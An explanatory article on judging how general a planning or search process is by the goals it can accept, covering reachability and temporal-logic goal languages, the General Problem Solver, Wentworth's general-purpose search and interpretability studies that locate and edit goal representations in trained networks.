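# Judging How General a Search Process Is by the Goals It Can Be Given

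## What it means to measure a search process by the goals it accepts

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding actions that will bring about a goal. A *search process* is a procedure that takes a goal and a description of the world and returns a plan. In route-finding software, for example, the goal is a destination, the description of the world is a road map, and the plan is a list of turns. Programs that schedule factories or steer warehouse robots do the same kind of work with other goals and other descriptions of the world.

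Researchers have more than one way to judge how general a search process is. One is to score it on the range of environments in which it does well, as measures of universal intelligence do. Another is to look at the kinds of goals a user can give it. Some programs accept only a destination, while others also accept conditions on the route, preferences between outcomes, or requests in plain English. The General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, took its goal as an input, and planning researchers have since developed many richer ways to write goals.

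### States, actions, plans and goals

A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, at the level of detail the planner uses. An *action* turns one state into another, and that change is a *transition*. A *plan* is a finite list of actions. Carrying out a plan from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions.

In the simplest setting, there are finitely many states, every action has exactly one outcome, and the planner always knows the current state. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. A planning problem adds a starting state s₀ and a set G of goal states, and a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if taking its actions in order from s₀ ends in a state in G. When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed list of actions may not be enough, so the search process returns a *policy*, a rule that chooses each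 action based on what has happened so far.

As an example, a small delivery world has four rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with one robot and one parcel. The robot can move one room left or right, pick up the parcel when they are in the same room, and put it down again. A state consists of the robot's location (four possibilities) and the parcel's location (one of the four rooms or the robot's grip, so five), which gives 4 × 5 = 20 states. If the robot starts in room 1 and the parcel in room 3, the plan "right, right, pick up, right, put down" delivers the parcel to room 4 along a trajectory of six states.

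At its simplest, a goal sorts trajectories into successes and failures. "The parcel is in room 4" holds in four of the 20 states, one for each room the robot could be in, and any trajectory that ends in one of those four is a success. A goal that only requires a trajectory to end in some set of states is a *reachability goal*. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) notes that classical planning concentrates on goals of this kind.

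A goal is distinct from the words or symbols that express it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow this distinction from linguistics, where sentences that differ in form can have the same meaning. For example, "The parcel is in room 4" and "the robot is not holding the parcel, and rooms 1 to 3 are free of it" are different goal statements that pick out the same four states. A *goal language* therefore consists of a set of statements and a rule that determines which trajectories satisfy each statement. The choice between two statements with the same meaning can still matter in practice. Abel and Ho compare eating out less with cooking at home more. These goals are close in meaning, but it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

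### Wentworth's definition

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) begins with an organiser whose jobs over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, shipping books abroad by Christmas and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. The organiser had done most of these jobs only once, and had done them decently. People seem to have some capacity for taking on nearly arbitrary goals, and Wentworth wanted to isolate the part of it that looks for promising plans. He defines a *general-purpose search* process as one that takes in a problem or goal "from a fairly broad range" and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition excludes gathering information, updating a model of the world and carrying out the plan.

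The definition deliberately leaves open how the search works internally. Wentworth was arguing against readers who pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. People planning a trip to the grocery store instead look for the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, settle that, and fill in the rest. When a commenter, TurnTrout, asked why he did not call it general-purpose planning, Wentworth answered that he wanted readers to think of classic search algorithms such as A*, a standard method for finding short paths through a graph, because those do not babble and prune whole plans either.

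He did emphasize that such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that it will pursue a different goal if you change only its goal input. A*, for example, can take any start and end point in a graph. Alex Flint had used the same word for physical systems in *The ground of optimization*. A robot that moves a vase to one spot will move it to another after a tiny change to a few memory registers, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll anywhere other than the bottom.

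The phrase "fairly broad" is imprecise. A* fits the definition, since a graph with a thousand points offers a thousand destinations. The organiser fits it too. Almost anyone would call the organiser more general, but the definition gives no way to tell by how much or in what respect. It also sets no threshold below which a process stops being general-purpose. According to Wentworth, a general-purpose search process need not solve every problem, or even every problem with a compact statement, because that task is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly). It should handle a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. A measure would have to specify how broad that range is and in which direction.

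### A rough scale of goal languages

The goals that planners and learning systems accept can be roughly ordered from narrow to broad. The narrowest goals are about end states, such as "the parcel is in room 4". Conditions over time come next, such as "take the parcel through room 2 before delivering it to room 4". *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses goals of this kind, based on linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time. Its sequential goals are met only if the agent reaches every subgoal in the right order. Preferences and rewards are broader still, and they grade trajectories instead of passing or failing them, as in "deliver the parcel, and the fewer moves the better". Ordinary sentences are the broadest. With "get the parcel out of the way before the visitors come", part of the task is deciding which trajectories would count as success. This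 order is convenient, but it is not a proven ranking. Abel and Ho rate eleven formal goal languages separately on what they can express and on how well they support computation and composition, and the languages that rate higher on one do not always rate higher on the other.

### Why a raw count of goals says little

Counting the accepted goals instead of using the scale would make the step from end states to trajectories so large that no other difference between two search processes could matter. In the delivery world, a reachability goal is a set of states, and 20 states have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty set, which can't be satisfied, and the full set, which always is. If goals can instead depend on whole trajectories, then even with trajectories limited to three states there are 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences, and so 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ sets of sequences, a number with 2,409 digits.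 (Recording the states is enough here because two successive states reveal the action between them.)

Most of the 8,000 sequences are impossible, because the robot cannot jump from room 1 to room 4 and the parcel cannot move by itself. Only 82 obey the rules of the delivery world. From the starting state above, with the robot in room 1 and the parcel in room 3, only two do. The robot has to go right, and then it either goes back or goes on. A goal can accept neither trajectory, only the first, only the second, or both, so for a planner limited to two actions, each of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ goals is equivalent to one of these four. The two trajectories also end in different states, so reachability goals can already separate them, and the richer language adds nothing in this case.

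If the robot starts in room 2 instead, it can leave and come back through either room 1 or room 3, and both trips end in room 2. A trajectory goal can require one trip and exclude the other, which no reachability goal can do. So the wider language does add something, but only one distinction that somebody might care about, and you can't tell that from the 2,409 digits.

Counting achieved goals can also make a bad planner look better than it is. From the original start, a program that ignores its goal and always returns the plan "right" ends with the robot in room 2 and the parcel in room 3. Exactly half of all sets of states contain that state, so the program achieves 524,288 of the 1,048,576 reachability goals. A perfect planner, which can reach every state and fails only on the empty set, achieves 1,048,575, not quite twice as many. If the goals are single states, the program achieves 1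 of 20 and the perfect planner achieves all 20. The score depends almost entirely on which goals are counted and how much weight each carries, which the total alone doesn't show.

### Accepting, stating and achieving

"This system can take any goal" may mean that the process accepts the goal, that the goal can be stated briefly in the language, or that the process achieves the goal. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

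A search process accepts a goal if some legal input expresses that goal. Different algorithms take different types of input. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to look for search inside neural networks, points out that the target of A* is a coordinate, while the target of Monte Carlo tree search (a method common in game-playing programs) is an evaluation function, which scores positions. The essay adds that nobody yet knows what type of target is used by search that a neural network has learned in training. A process can easily accept many goals. For example, a program with a text box accepts every English sentence, even if it gives the same reply to all of them.

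Two languages can cover the same 2²⁰ goals but differ in how much a user has to write. If the only way to write a goal is to list its states, "the parcel is not in room 2" takes a list of 16 states, while a language with a word for "not" needs a single clause. But no language can state most of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ trajectory goals briefly. Fewer than 2⁷⁹⁹⁰ strings of zeros and ones are shorter than 7,990 bits, so in any language, fewer than one in a thousand of these goals can have a statement shorter than that. A language that covers all of them can be brief for only a tiny fraction, and its usefulness depends on whether that fraction contains the goals people have.

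Wentworth's test for achievement is to work out the consequences of the plan and check whether they solve the problem or score well under the goal specification. The test does not require knowing how the process found the plan, but it does require a goal definite enough to check against. It also requires a comparison with what was possible, since a planner that returns nothing for an impossible goal has made no mistake. Wentworth's definition requires a search process both to accept a broad range of goals and to achieve them, so a measure that records only the goal language covers the first requirement but not the second.

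### Sourbut's objection

In a comment on the same post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is slightly too general, because it seems to include matrix inversion for least squares. Least squares is the standard way of fitting a line or a similar model to data. Given a table of measurements X and a list of observed values y, it finds the coefficients w that bring Xw as close to y as possible. When the inverse exists, the formula w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy gives the answer. The formula takes in a problem and returns a solution without considering any alternatives. Sourbut would class it as a powerful heuristic and keep the word "search" for algorithms that evaluate, promote or otherwise weigh proposals. On his account, search does occur in choosing the formula, when a person notices that a problem has the right features, recalls least squares, and judges that it will work.

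Control theory supplies an example that is clearly planning, as fitting a line may not be. The Stanford lecture *Controllability and state transfer* treats systems in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and an input, and considers the smallest inputs that steer such a system from zero to a desired state. For example, suppose a cart starts at rest at position 0. At every tick, the cart moves by its current speed, and then a push changes the speed. Pushing by p and then by v − p puts the cart at position p with speed v after two ticks. Pushing by 3 and then by −3 stops it at position 3. With more ticks, many plans would work, and a matrix formula gives the one with the least total squared push. The formula accepts infinitely many goals, each stated in a couple of numbers, and achieves all of them, so by raw count it beats any planner for the delivery world.

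Sourbut asked in passing whether "fairly broad" already excludes such cases. It does not if breadth means the number of goals, but judging breadth by the forms those goals can take works better. The cart formula takes only one form, "be exactly at this point at this time", which is a reachability goal with a single state in its set. It cannot express "never pass position 2" or "stop at 3 or at −5, whichever takes less effort". That puts it at the bottom of the scale, although someone would still have to draw a line to exclude it altogether. Widening the goals also tends to bring back the weighing of proposals, which Sourbut found missing. To handle "3 or −5", for example, a program can run the formula once for each stopping point and compare the totals, 3² + 3² = 18 against 5² + 5² = 50.

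A program can accept a wide range of goals without weighing alternatives when it runs. In the delivery world, a table with one row for every combination of reachability goal and starting state would have 2²⁰ × 20 rows, about 21 million, which fits easily on a laptop. If someone filled the table with correct plans in advance, a program that looked up its answers there would accept and achieve every reachability goal that any plan can achieve. No such table could exist for the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ trajectory goals, so a program that handled them all would have to work from the content of each goal. A large enough range of goals can therefore rule out memorised answers, but it does not show whether the program compares alternatives or applies a formula that covers the whole range. Anyone who shares Sourbut's view of search would have to look inside the program to find out.

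## Separating the goal from the world description and the search method

The first test of a search process's generality is to change only its goal input and see whether it produces a plan for the new goal. If someone also has to adjust the description of the world or retune the search method, part of the generality comes from that person rather than the program.

Suppose a planner for the delivery world uses A*, which chooses what to explore next by adding the length of the path so far to a *heuristic*, an estimate of the length remaining. Its programmer wrote the estimate as "the number of rooms between the parcel and room 4". Given the new goal "the parcel is in room 1", this planner explores in the wrong direction first. With 20 states it still finds a plan, but in a warehouse with millions of states it might run out of time. A second planner counts the rooms between the parcel and the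 room named in the goal, so its estimate doesn't need to be rewritten. Both planners accept the same goals, and the difference between them shows up only when a tester changes the goal without changing the estimate.

### Widening the goals of the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver (GPS) to separate problem-solving methods from any particular subject. A user described a task by giving an initial situation, a desired situation and a set of permitted actions, called operators. GPS compared the current situation with the desired one, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If that operator could not yet be applied, GPS made meeting its conditions a subgoal. In the delivery world, the difference might be that the parcel is in the wrong room. The robot could carry the parcel to the right room, but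 it has to be holding the parcel first, so reaching the parcel becomes the subgoal.

By the mid-1960s, the General Problem Solver (GPS) had solved only three kinds of task. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) tried to widen what GPS could represent without changing its methods. This was close to a controlled experiment, and it exposed a conflict between making the representation loose enough to express many tasks and ensuring that the methods could work on whatever it expressed.

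In the old version, the desired situation was described by a single tree pattern with variables. An expression such as x + 0 is a tree with "+" at the top and x and 0 below it. The pattern "anything + 0" matches both that tree and the tree for 3y + 0. Patterns like this suit a logic exercise in which the user knows what formula to reach.

Patterns could not express the goal of integration. Someone who asks for an integral knows in advance only that the answer will contain no integral sign. The integral of x is x²/2 and the integral of cos x is sin x (leaving out the constants), and the trees for these answers have different symbols at the top. A pattern consisting of a single variable would match both answers, but it would also match the unsolved integral. A pattern can require symbols at particular places in the tree, but its variables match anything, so it cannot ban a symbol from the whole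 tree.

Ernst and Newell therefore let the desired situation be a set of constraints. "No integral sign in the expression" is one constraint, and it applies at every point in the tree. This change allowed GPS to accept goals that people actually had but could not previously give it.

GPS's designers rejected a more general option, which was to let the user supply the goal as a program that answers yes or no for any situation. This would have covered every goal a computer can check, but GPS could only have used the program to test situations and could not have analysed it. When a situation fails the integral constraint, GPS can use the constraint to identify the offending symbol and look for an operator that removes it. GPS made progress by reducing differences, and a "no" from a program it could not analyse would have given it no difference to reduce.

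The revised GPS received eleven kinds of task. Besides integration, they included the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, parsing sentences and measuring water with jugs. One of the eleven, the bridges of Königsberg, has no solution. It asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. In such a walk, only the land areas where it starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, but all four areas in Königsberg do. GPS could therefore accept eleven kinds of task, but at most ten of them had a solution.

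Ernst and Newell widened the ways of describing objects and operators as well as goals, so the rise from three to eleven tasks does not measure the goal language alone. Some of the new tasks needed a richer world description more than a richer goal.

### Generality against power

The wider version of GPS could still accept the logic goals, but it could no longer solve some logic tasks that the older version had solved. Ernst and Newell had simplified the differences to make them work across so many representations, and on those tasks the simplified differences no longer guided the search. GPS had gained *generality*, the range of tasks it could take on, and lost some *power*, its ability to solve them. The methods stayed fixed in outline, but the information they used got worse, so even this careful separation of representation from method was incomplete.

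The loss points to the main objection to judging a search process by its goal language alone, which is that a program with no guidance ranks well above GPS. Blind generate-and-test generates every possible plan in turn and tests each one against the goal. It accepts any goal that comes with a test, including goals given as opaque programs, which Ernst and Newell turned down. Newell and Simon (1975), in *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, even defined a problem in these terms, as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates.

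The blind program has little power, though, since it will achieve almost none of the goals it accepts. The delivery world has four actions, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 plans of five actions, and the program finds a delivery almost instantly. A task that needs 50 actions has 4⁵⁰ candidate plans, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion plans per second would take some 40 trillion years.

One reply is to count only goals achieved within a fixed time limit, which corrects the blind program's inflated score. Another is to ask how much of the information in the goal the process uses. A tester could give a planner the same goal twice, once as constraints it can read and once as a yes-or-no test whose contents it can't inspect. If the planner is no faster with the constraints, its wide goal language isn't helping it search.

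### Moving the line with three coins

Changing only the goal requires a clear line between the goal and the world description. One of the eleven tasks shows how easily a user can move that line. Three coins lie on a table, each move turns over two of them, and the player has to make all three show the same face in exactly three moves.

Three coins start as tails, heads, tails, and each move turns over two of them. Turning over the outer two makes all three heads, so a planner whose only goal is to make the coins match would stop after one move. The condition "in exactly three moves" applies to the trajectory. Seven of the 27 possible three-move sequences end with the coins alike, for example turning over the first two coins, turning them back, and then turning over the outer two.

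GPS's desired situations described a single moment, so Ernst and Newell added a counter to the state, which now consists of the three coins and the number of moves made so far. The goal becomes "the coins match and the counter is at three". Because the counter runs from 0 to 3, the world description grows from eight states to 32. A human player still faces the same puzzle, but its goal has changed from a condition over time to a reachability goal, the lowest level on the scale of goal languages.

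A goal language therefore has a definite place on the scale only relative to a fixed world description. An assessor should settle that description before choosing the goals and not change it afterward. Under this rule, a counter that stops at three lets GPS accept "in exactly two moves" but not "in exactly five", because the longer count would need a new state. Without the rule, a user could turn many goals into reachability goals by adding the memory each one needs. Planning researchers have since automated this conversion by adding automata to the state, and some measures of intelligence put the whole reward inside the environment.

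### Looking for a goal slot in a trained system

GPS had a labelled place for the desired situation because its programmers wrote one. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody labels its parts. It may have no *goal slot*, a single place that stores the goal for the rest of the system to use.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed a way to make a trained AI system pursue a goal its developers had chosen. They would find the system's internal concept for that goal, find its internal search process, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. He was betting that the system would contain a retargetable search process. *The Plan* (John, 2025), an annual update on Wentworth's research, still ends its outline with retargeting the search.

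In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the assumption. He called it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by weak arguments. He also argued that training selects strongly for efficient computation, and search is inefficient compared with heuristics. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it generated. Changing the rule for choosing among them does little if they were all generated for the old goal.

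Wentworth thought Shah was picturing brute force and pointed to A* as a counterexample. Shah replied that A* makes retargeting harder, because changing the goal means changing the heuristic too, and a good heuristic is very specific to its goal. The first delivery planner above has this fault. Wentworth answered that a program can generate its own heuristics by *relaxation*, which means ignoring some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the same calculation works for any other destination.

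Shah and Wentworth turned out to be discussing different systems. Shah meant a system that consists entirely of search and has one permanent goal, and he saw no reason why training would not fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth meant a system that repeatedly calls a search routine on subproblems, as a route planner going from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a way to Sacramento. The routine has to accept new goals because the system keeps giving it new ones. Shah asked what there would be to retarget, since another part of the system was choosing the goals. Wentworth replied that only the outermost call would be retargeted, and the system would still set its own subproblems. Shah agreed that a trained program could plausibly have this design and said he had no strong reason to expect retargeting to fail there. But he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training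 domains, with search playing a minor role.

Shah also did not expect that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth basically did, though he thought the result would be quite different from a human, because most people mostly act out of habit and seldom use their search process.

### How far heuristics survive a change of goal

Much of this dispute depends on johnswentworth's claim, in the post where he defined general-purpose search, that heuristics depend on the environment but hardly on the goal. For example, finding a free slot first helps a person with a full calendar plan a workout, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. He attributed this to the constraints that all problems in an environment share, such as limited time and money or the laws of physics. The same few constraints tend to bind whatever the goal is, so heuristics that come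 from relaxing the other constraints will carry over from one goal to another.

Another commenter on the retargeting proposal offered chess as a counterexample. The chess program Stockfish combines search with fast heuristics for judging which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would stop helping, although the board and the rules would be the same. (A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so this goal is trivial if taken literally. Keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40 would be a better example.) The commenter thought finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process.

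Both examples are sound, but they support different conclusions because their goals take different forms. Wentworth's maze goals all have the form "be at this point", so one distance calculation serves them all. The chess example replaces winning with a quantity to maximise, and a judgement about who will win is little help in estimating that quantity. In the delivery world, counting the rooms between the parcel and its destination helps with every goal of the form "the parcel is in room k" but is useless for "the robot visits every room and comes back". So Wentworth's claim holds best within a narrow goal language and can fail in more cases when the language is richer. A tester who only swaps one destination for another will therefore overestimate how retargetable a planner is.

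### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Experiments on trained networks have found parts that carry the goal, but these are rarely fully separate from the rest of the network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to walk to a piece of cheese in a maze. About halfway through the network, eleven channels, or grids of internal values, tracked the cheese's position. Raising a single value out of 32,768 often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also carry its location. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had always been during training. The network still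 tended to head towards that corner, and editing the channels did not remove this tendency.

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares, has part of its goal built into its search method. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that it plans by growing path segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Anyone can change the targets, because they are on the board. But training also penalized the network 0.1 points per step, and the resulting preference for short paths is not stored as an editable value. Segments grow only a few squares at a time, so a shorter path usually connects first and suppresses the alternatives. To make the network take the longer of two paths, the researchers had to exploit the way it plans.

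In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid. They decoded from its internal activity a coarse map with the approximate position of the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. Once the model had reasoned about its next move, its activity held less information about the map and more about the move. Decoding of this kind shows that information about the goal is present in the network, but not that editing it would send the model to a different square.

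The strongest evidence for a portable internal goal comes from programming. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text, whose output carries the next task. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ one just before the code for the task began, the model carried out the same operation 96% of the time. The output specifies the operation but not how to perform it, as a goal input should. It still isn't a slot in the GPS sense, because cutting those 122 heads off from the task description left the model's performance largely intact, and only cutting off a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply. The researchers also propose that the model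 keeps rereading the prompt and comparing the task with the code written so far, instead of storing the goal as it works. They could redirect it halfway through a task by controlling what the heads read from the prompt.

The practical way to change a language model's goal is to change the prompt. But the prompt also contains the world description, and often advice on method, with no firm boundary between them. Arghal and colleagues built one grid with a key but no door for it to open. The key was part of the world and irrelevant to the goal, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

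## Placing a goal language: end states and conditions over time

Once the world description is fixed, an assessor can compare the goals that different search processes accept. Each goal amounts to the set of trajectories that satisfy it, so one goal language is at least as expressive as another if it can express every set that the other can.

### Goals about the last state

One of the simplest goal languages comes from STRIPS, an early planning program. A state is a set of *atoms*, simple facts such as "the parcel is in room 4", and any atom missing from the set is false. A goal is also a set of atoms, and a trajectory succeeds if its last state contains all of them. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) still define planning tasks this way in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*.

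The delivery world needs nine atoms: four for the robot's room, four for the room where the parcel lies, and one for the robot holding it. They form 2⁹ = 512 possible goals, but most are contradictory, such as those that put the parcel in two rooms at once. A satisfiable goal includes at most one atom for the robot's room and at most one for the parcel's place, so these goals cover 5 × 6 = 30 of the 1,048,576 sets of states, and none of them expresses "the parcel is in room 3 or room 4."

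Allowing "not" in front of an atom fixes that example, because the user can rule out rooms 1 and 2 and the robot's grip. There are now 15 × 31 = 465 satisfiable goals. Each still restricts the robot and the parcel separately, so none picks out the four states in which the parcel lies in the same room as the robot. A language with unrestricted "and", "or" and "not" can express every set of states, since the user can describe each wanted state in full and join the descriptions with "or". *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) uses formulas of this kind for reachability goals.

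### Two trajectories with the same last state

A formula about the last state cannot distinguish two trajectories that end in the same state. If one of them satisfies a goal and the other does not, the goal is a *temporally extended goal*, which means that its satisfaction depends on the whole trajectory. If no such pair exists, the goal is to end in G, the set of last states of the successful trajectories.

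Suppose the robot and the parcel both start in room 2, and the parcel has to lie in room 3 for an inspection before it lies in room 4. On a direct trip, the robot picks up the parcel, moves right twice and puts it down. On a trip with a stop, it also puts the parcel down in room 3 and picks it up again. Both trips end with the robot and the parcel in room 4, but only the trip with a stop meets the goal. A planner limited to reachability goals therefore can't accept this goal.

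The result would be different if the robot itself had to visit room 3 before room 4. The rooms are in a row, so a robot that starts in room 2 has to pass through room 3 to reach room 4, and the condition on the order adds nothing. If a second corridor bypassed room 3, the condition would rule out routes that use it to reach room 4 first. A fair comparison of two goal languages therefore has to cover all worlds, because a difference between them may not show up in a single world.

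dos Santos and colleagues built a planner for a modest extension of reachability goals. Their *extended reachability goal* has two parts: a formula for the last state and a formula that must hold in every state on the way there. It covers "deliver the parcel to room 4 without entering room 1", which PRP and PR2, the two planners they used for comparison, could not accept. It does not cover the inspection. The trip with a stop passes through every state of the direct trip and one more, so any condition that holds throughout the trip with a stop also holds throughout the direct trip.

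### Linear temporal logic

To express the inspection goal, a language needs a way to refer to particular moments and their order. LTL does this with a few operators. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, and its standard form describes trajectories that never end. LTLf has the same syntax but describes finite trajectories, such as those that plans produce. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build its formulas from atoms A by this rule:

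φ ::= A | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ○ means "next" and U means "until". We number the moments of the trajectory from 0 to evaluate a formula.

- An atom is true at moment i if the state at that moment contains it.
- ○φ is true at moment i if there is a moment i + 1 and φ is true then.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at moment i if φ₂ is true at some moment j, with j at or after i, and φ₁ is true at every moment from i up to but not including j.

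A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. ◇φ ("eventually φ") is short for "true U φ", and □φ ("always φ") is short for ¬◇¬φ. In the delivery world, for i from 1 to 4, let rᵢ mean that the robot is in room i and pᵢ that the parcel lies in room i. Let h mean that the robot holds the parcel.

| Formula | Read aloud | Direct trip | Trip with a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○h | At the next moment, the robot holds the parcel | true | true |
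| ◇p₃ | At some moment, the parcel lies in room 3 | false | true |
| □¬r₁ | The robot is never in room 1 | true | true |
| ¬p₄ U p₃ | The parcel stays out of room 4 until it lies in room 3 | false | true |

The inspection goal is (¬p₄ U p₃) ∧ ◇p₄. On the trip with a stop, the parcel is in room 2 at moment 0, in room 3 at moment 3 and in room 4 at moment 6, and the robot holds it at the other moments. Atom p₃ is true at moment 3 and p₄ is false at moments 0, 1 and 2, so the "until" part is true. The ◇p₄ part is true because the parcel is in room 4 at moment 6. On the direct trip, p₃ is never true, so the "until" part is false, and so is the whole formula.

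"Room 3 before room 4" can also mean ◇(p₃ ∧ ◇p₄), which requires only that the parcel be in room 3 at some point and in room 4 later. If the parcel goes to room 4, then room 3, then room 4 again, its trajectory satisfies this formula but not the stricter one. People who write missions for robots often face such choices. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) lists Ordered Patrolling and Strict Ordered Patrolling as separate patterns and comes with a tool that turns structured English into formulas.

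Every reachability goal can be written as an LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate ¬○true as Last, because it holds only at the last moment of a trajectory. ◇(Last ∧ φ) then means that the trajectory ends in a state where φ is true, whereas ◇φ also accepts a trajectory that reaches such a state and then leaves it. The difference doesn't matter if a planner can stop as soon as φ is true, but it does for the goal "visit room 4 and finish in room 1".

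Temporal operators can also specify a fixed number of steps. In the three-coins puzzle, the General Problem Solver needed a counter in its state to handle "in exactly three moves". LTLf expresses that goal as ○○○(Last ∧ the coins match), so the puzzle keeps its original eight states.

De Giacomo and Vardi cite a 1996 paper by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza as an early use of temporal logic for planning goals. Bacchus and Kabanza's language could express classical goals, deadlines, and conditions to maintain or avoid. It could also express goals about all objects of some kind or at least one of them. They implemented a planner that generated plans for these goals.

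A planner pursuing a temporally extended goal may need to remember what has already happened, whereas for a reachability goal the current state is enough to work out what remains to be done. Under the inspection goal, for example, a robot holding the parcel in room 3 may or may not have already made the stop, and the state doesn't show which. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a new goal while still pursuing an old one. The new plan has to satisfy the old goal counting from the start of the trajectory and the new goal counting from the present moment.

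### Every second moment

LTLf still can't express some simple goals, such as requiring the robot to be in room 1 at moments 0, 2, 4 and so on, while letting it be anywhere in between. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can't place conditions of this kind on a path, such as reaching φ after an even number of steps.

This gap doesn't show in the original delivery world, because every action there either changes the robot's room number by one or changes whether it holds the parcel. If the robot starts empty-handed in room 1, the even moments are exactly those when it is empty-handed in an odd-numbered room or holding the parcel in an even-numbered one. An LTLf formula can describe those states, so it can identify the even moments from the state alone.

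If the robot can also wait, its room no longer indicates whether the current moment is odd or even. If it waits in room 1 for a while and then steps into room 2, where the trajectory ends, it meets the goal only if it arrives at an odd-numbered moment. For any given LTLf formula, after a certain number of waits, one more wait doesn't change whether the formula is true. But one more wait always changes whether the robot meets the goal, so no LTLf formula expresses this goal.

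De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) to fill the gap. A *trace* is what logicians call a trajectory, usually one that records only which atoms are true at each moment. LDLf adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trajectory, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and ends at a moment when φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ is true if every matching stretch ends at such a moment. The pattern (true; true)\* matches any even number of steps, including zero, so the new goal is [(true; true)\*]r₁.

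LDLf can express everything that LTLf can. For example, ○φ becomes ⟨true⟩φ. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) compares the two with classical logics. LTLf matches first-order logic, which can refer to individual moments and their order. LDLf matches monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of moments. Sets make it easy to require that the robot be in room 1 at every even-numbered moment: there is a set of moments that contains moment 0 and exactly one of every two neighbouring moments, and the robot is in room 1 at each moment in the set.

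Even LDLf can express only conditions that can be checked with a fixed amount of memory, because it is based on regular expressions. Checking that "the robot spends as many moments in room 1 as in room 3" requires a count that can grow without bound when the robot is free to wait, so no LDLf formula expresses this condition for trajectories of every length.

### Goals for trajectories that never end

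Some goals, such as keeping a patrol going, make sense only if the trajectory never ends. On an infinite trajectory, □◇p₄ requires the parcel to be in room 4 infinitely often, and ◇□p₄ requires it to stay there forever from some point on. On a finite trajectory, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, both formulas require only that the parcel be in room 4 at the end. An assessor therefore has to know whether trajectories are finite or infinite, as well as the syntax, to tell whether these formulas express two different temporally extended goals or a single reachability goal.

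Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, reach infinite trajectories by a different route. In LTLf+, published at a conference in 2025, the user writes an ordinary LTLf formula Φ and then specifies which initial stretches of the infinite trajectory must satisfy it:

- ∀Φ requires every initial stretch to satisfy Φ, as in "the robot never enters room 1". This is a *safety* goal.
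- ∃Φ requires at least one to satisfy it, as in "the parcel reaches room 4 at some point". This is a *guarantee* goal.
- ∀∃Φ requires infinitely many to satisfy it, as in "the robot keeps returning to room 1".
- ∃∀Φ requires all but finitely many to satisfy it, as in "the parcel eventually stays in room 4 for good".

Users can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". PPLTL+ works the same way, but its inner formulas refer back from the last moment of a stretch, with operators such as "yesterday" and "once in the past". In that style, a loose version of the inspection goal is "the parcel lies in room 4 now and once lay in room 3".

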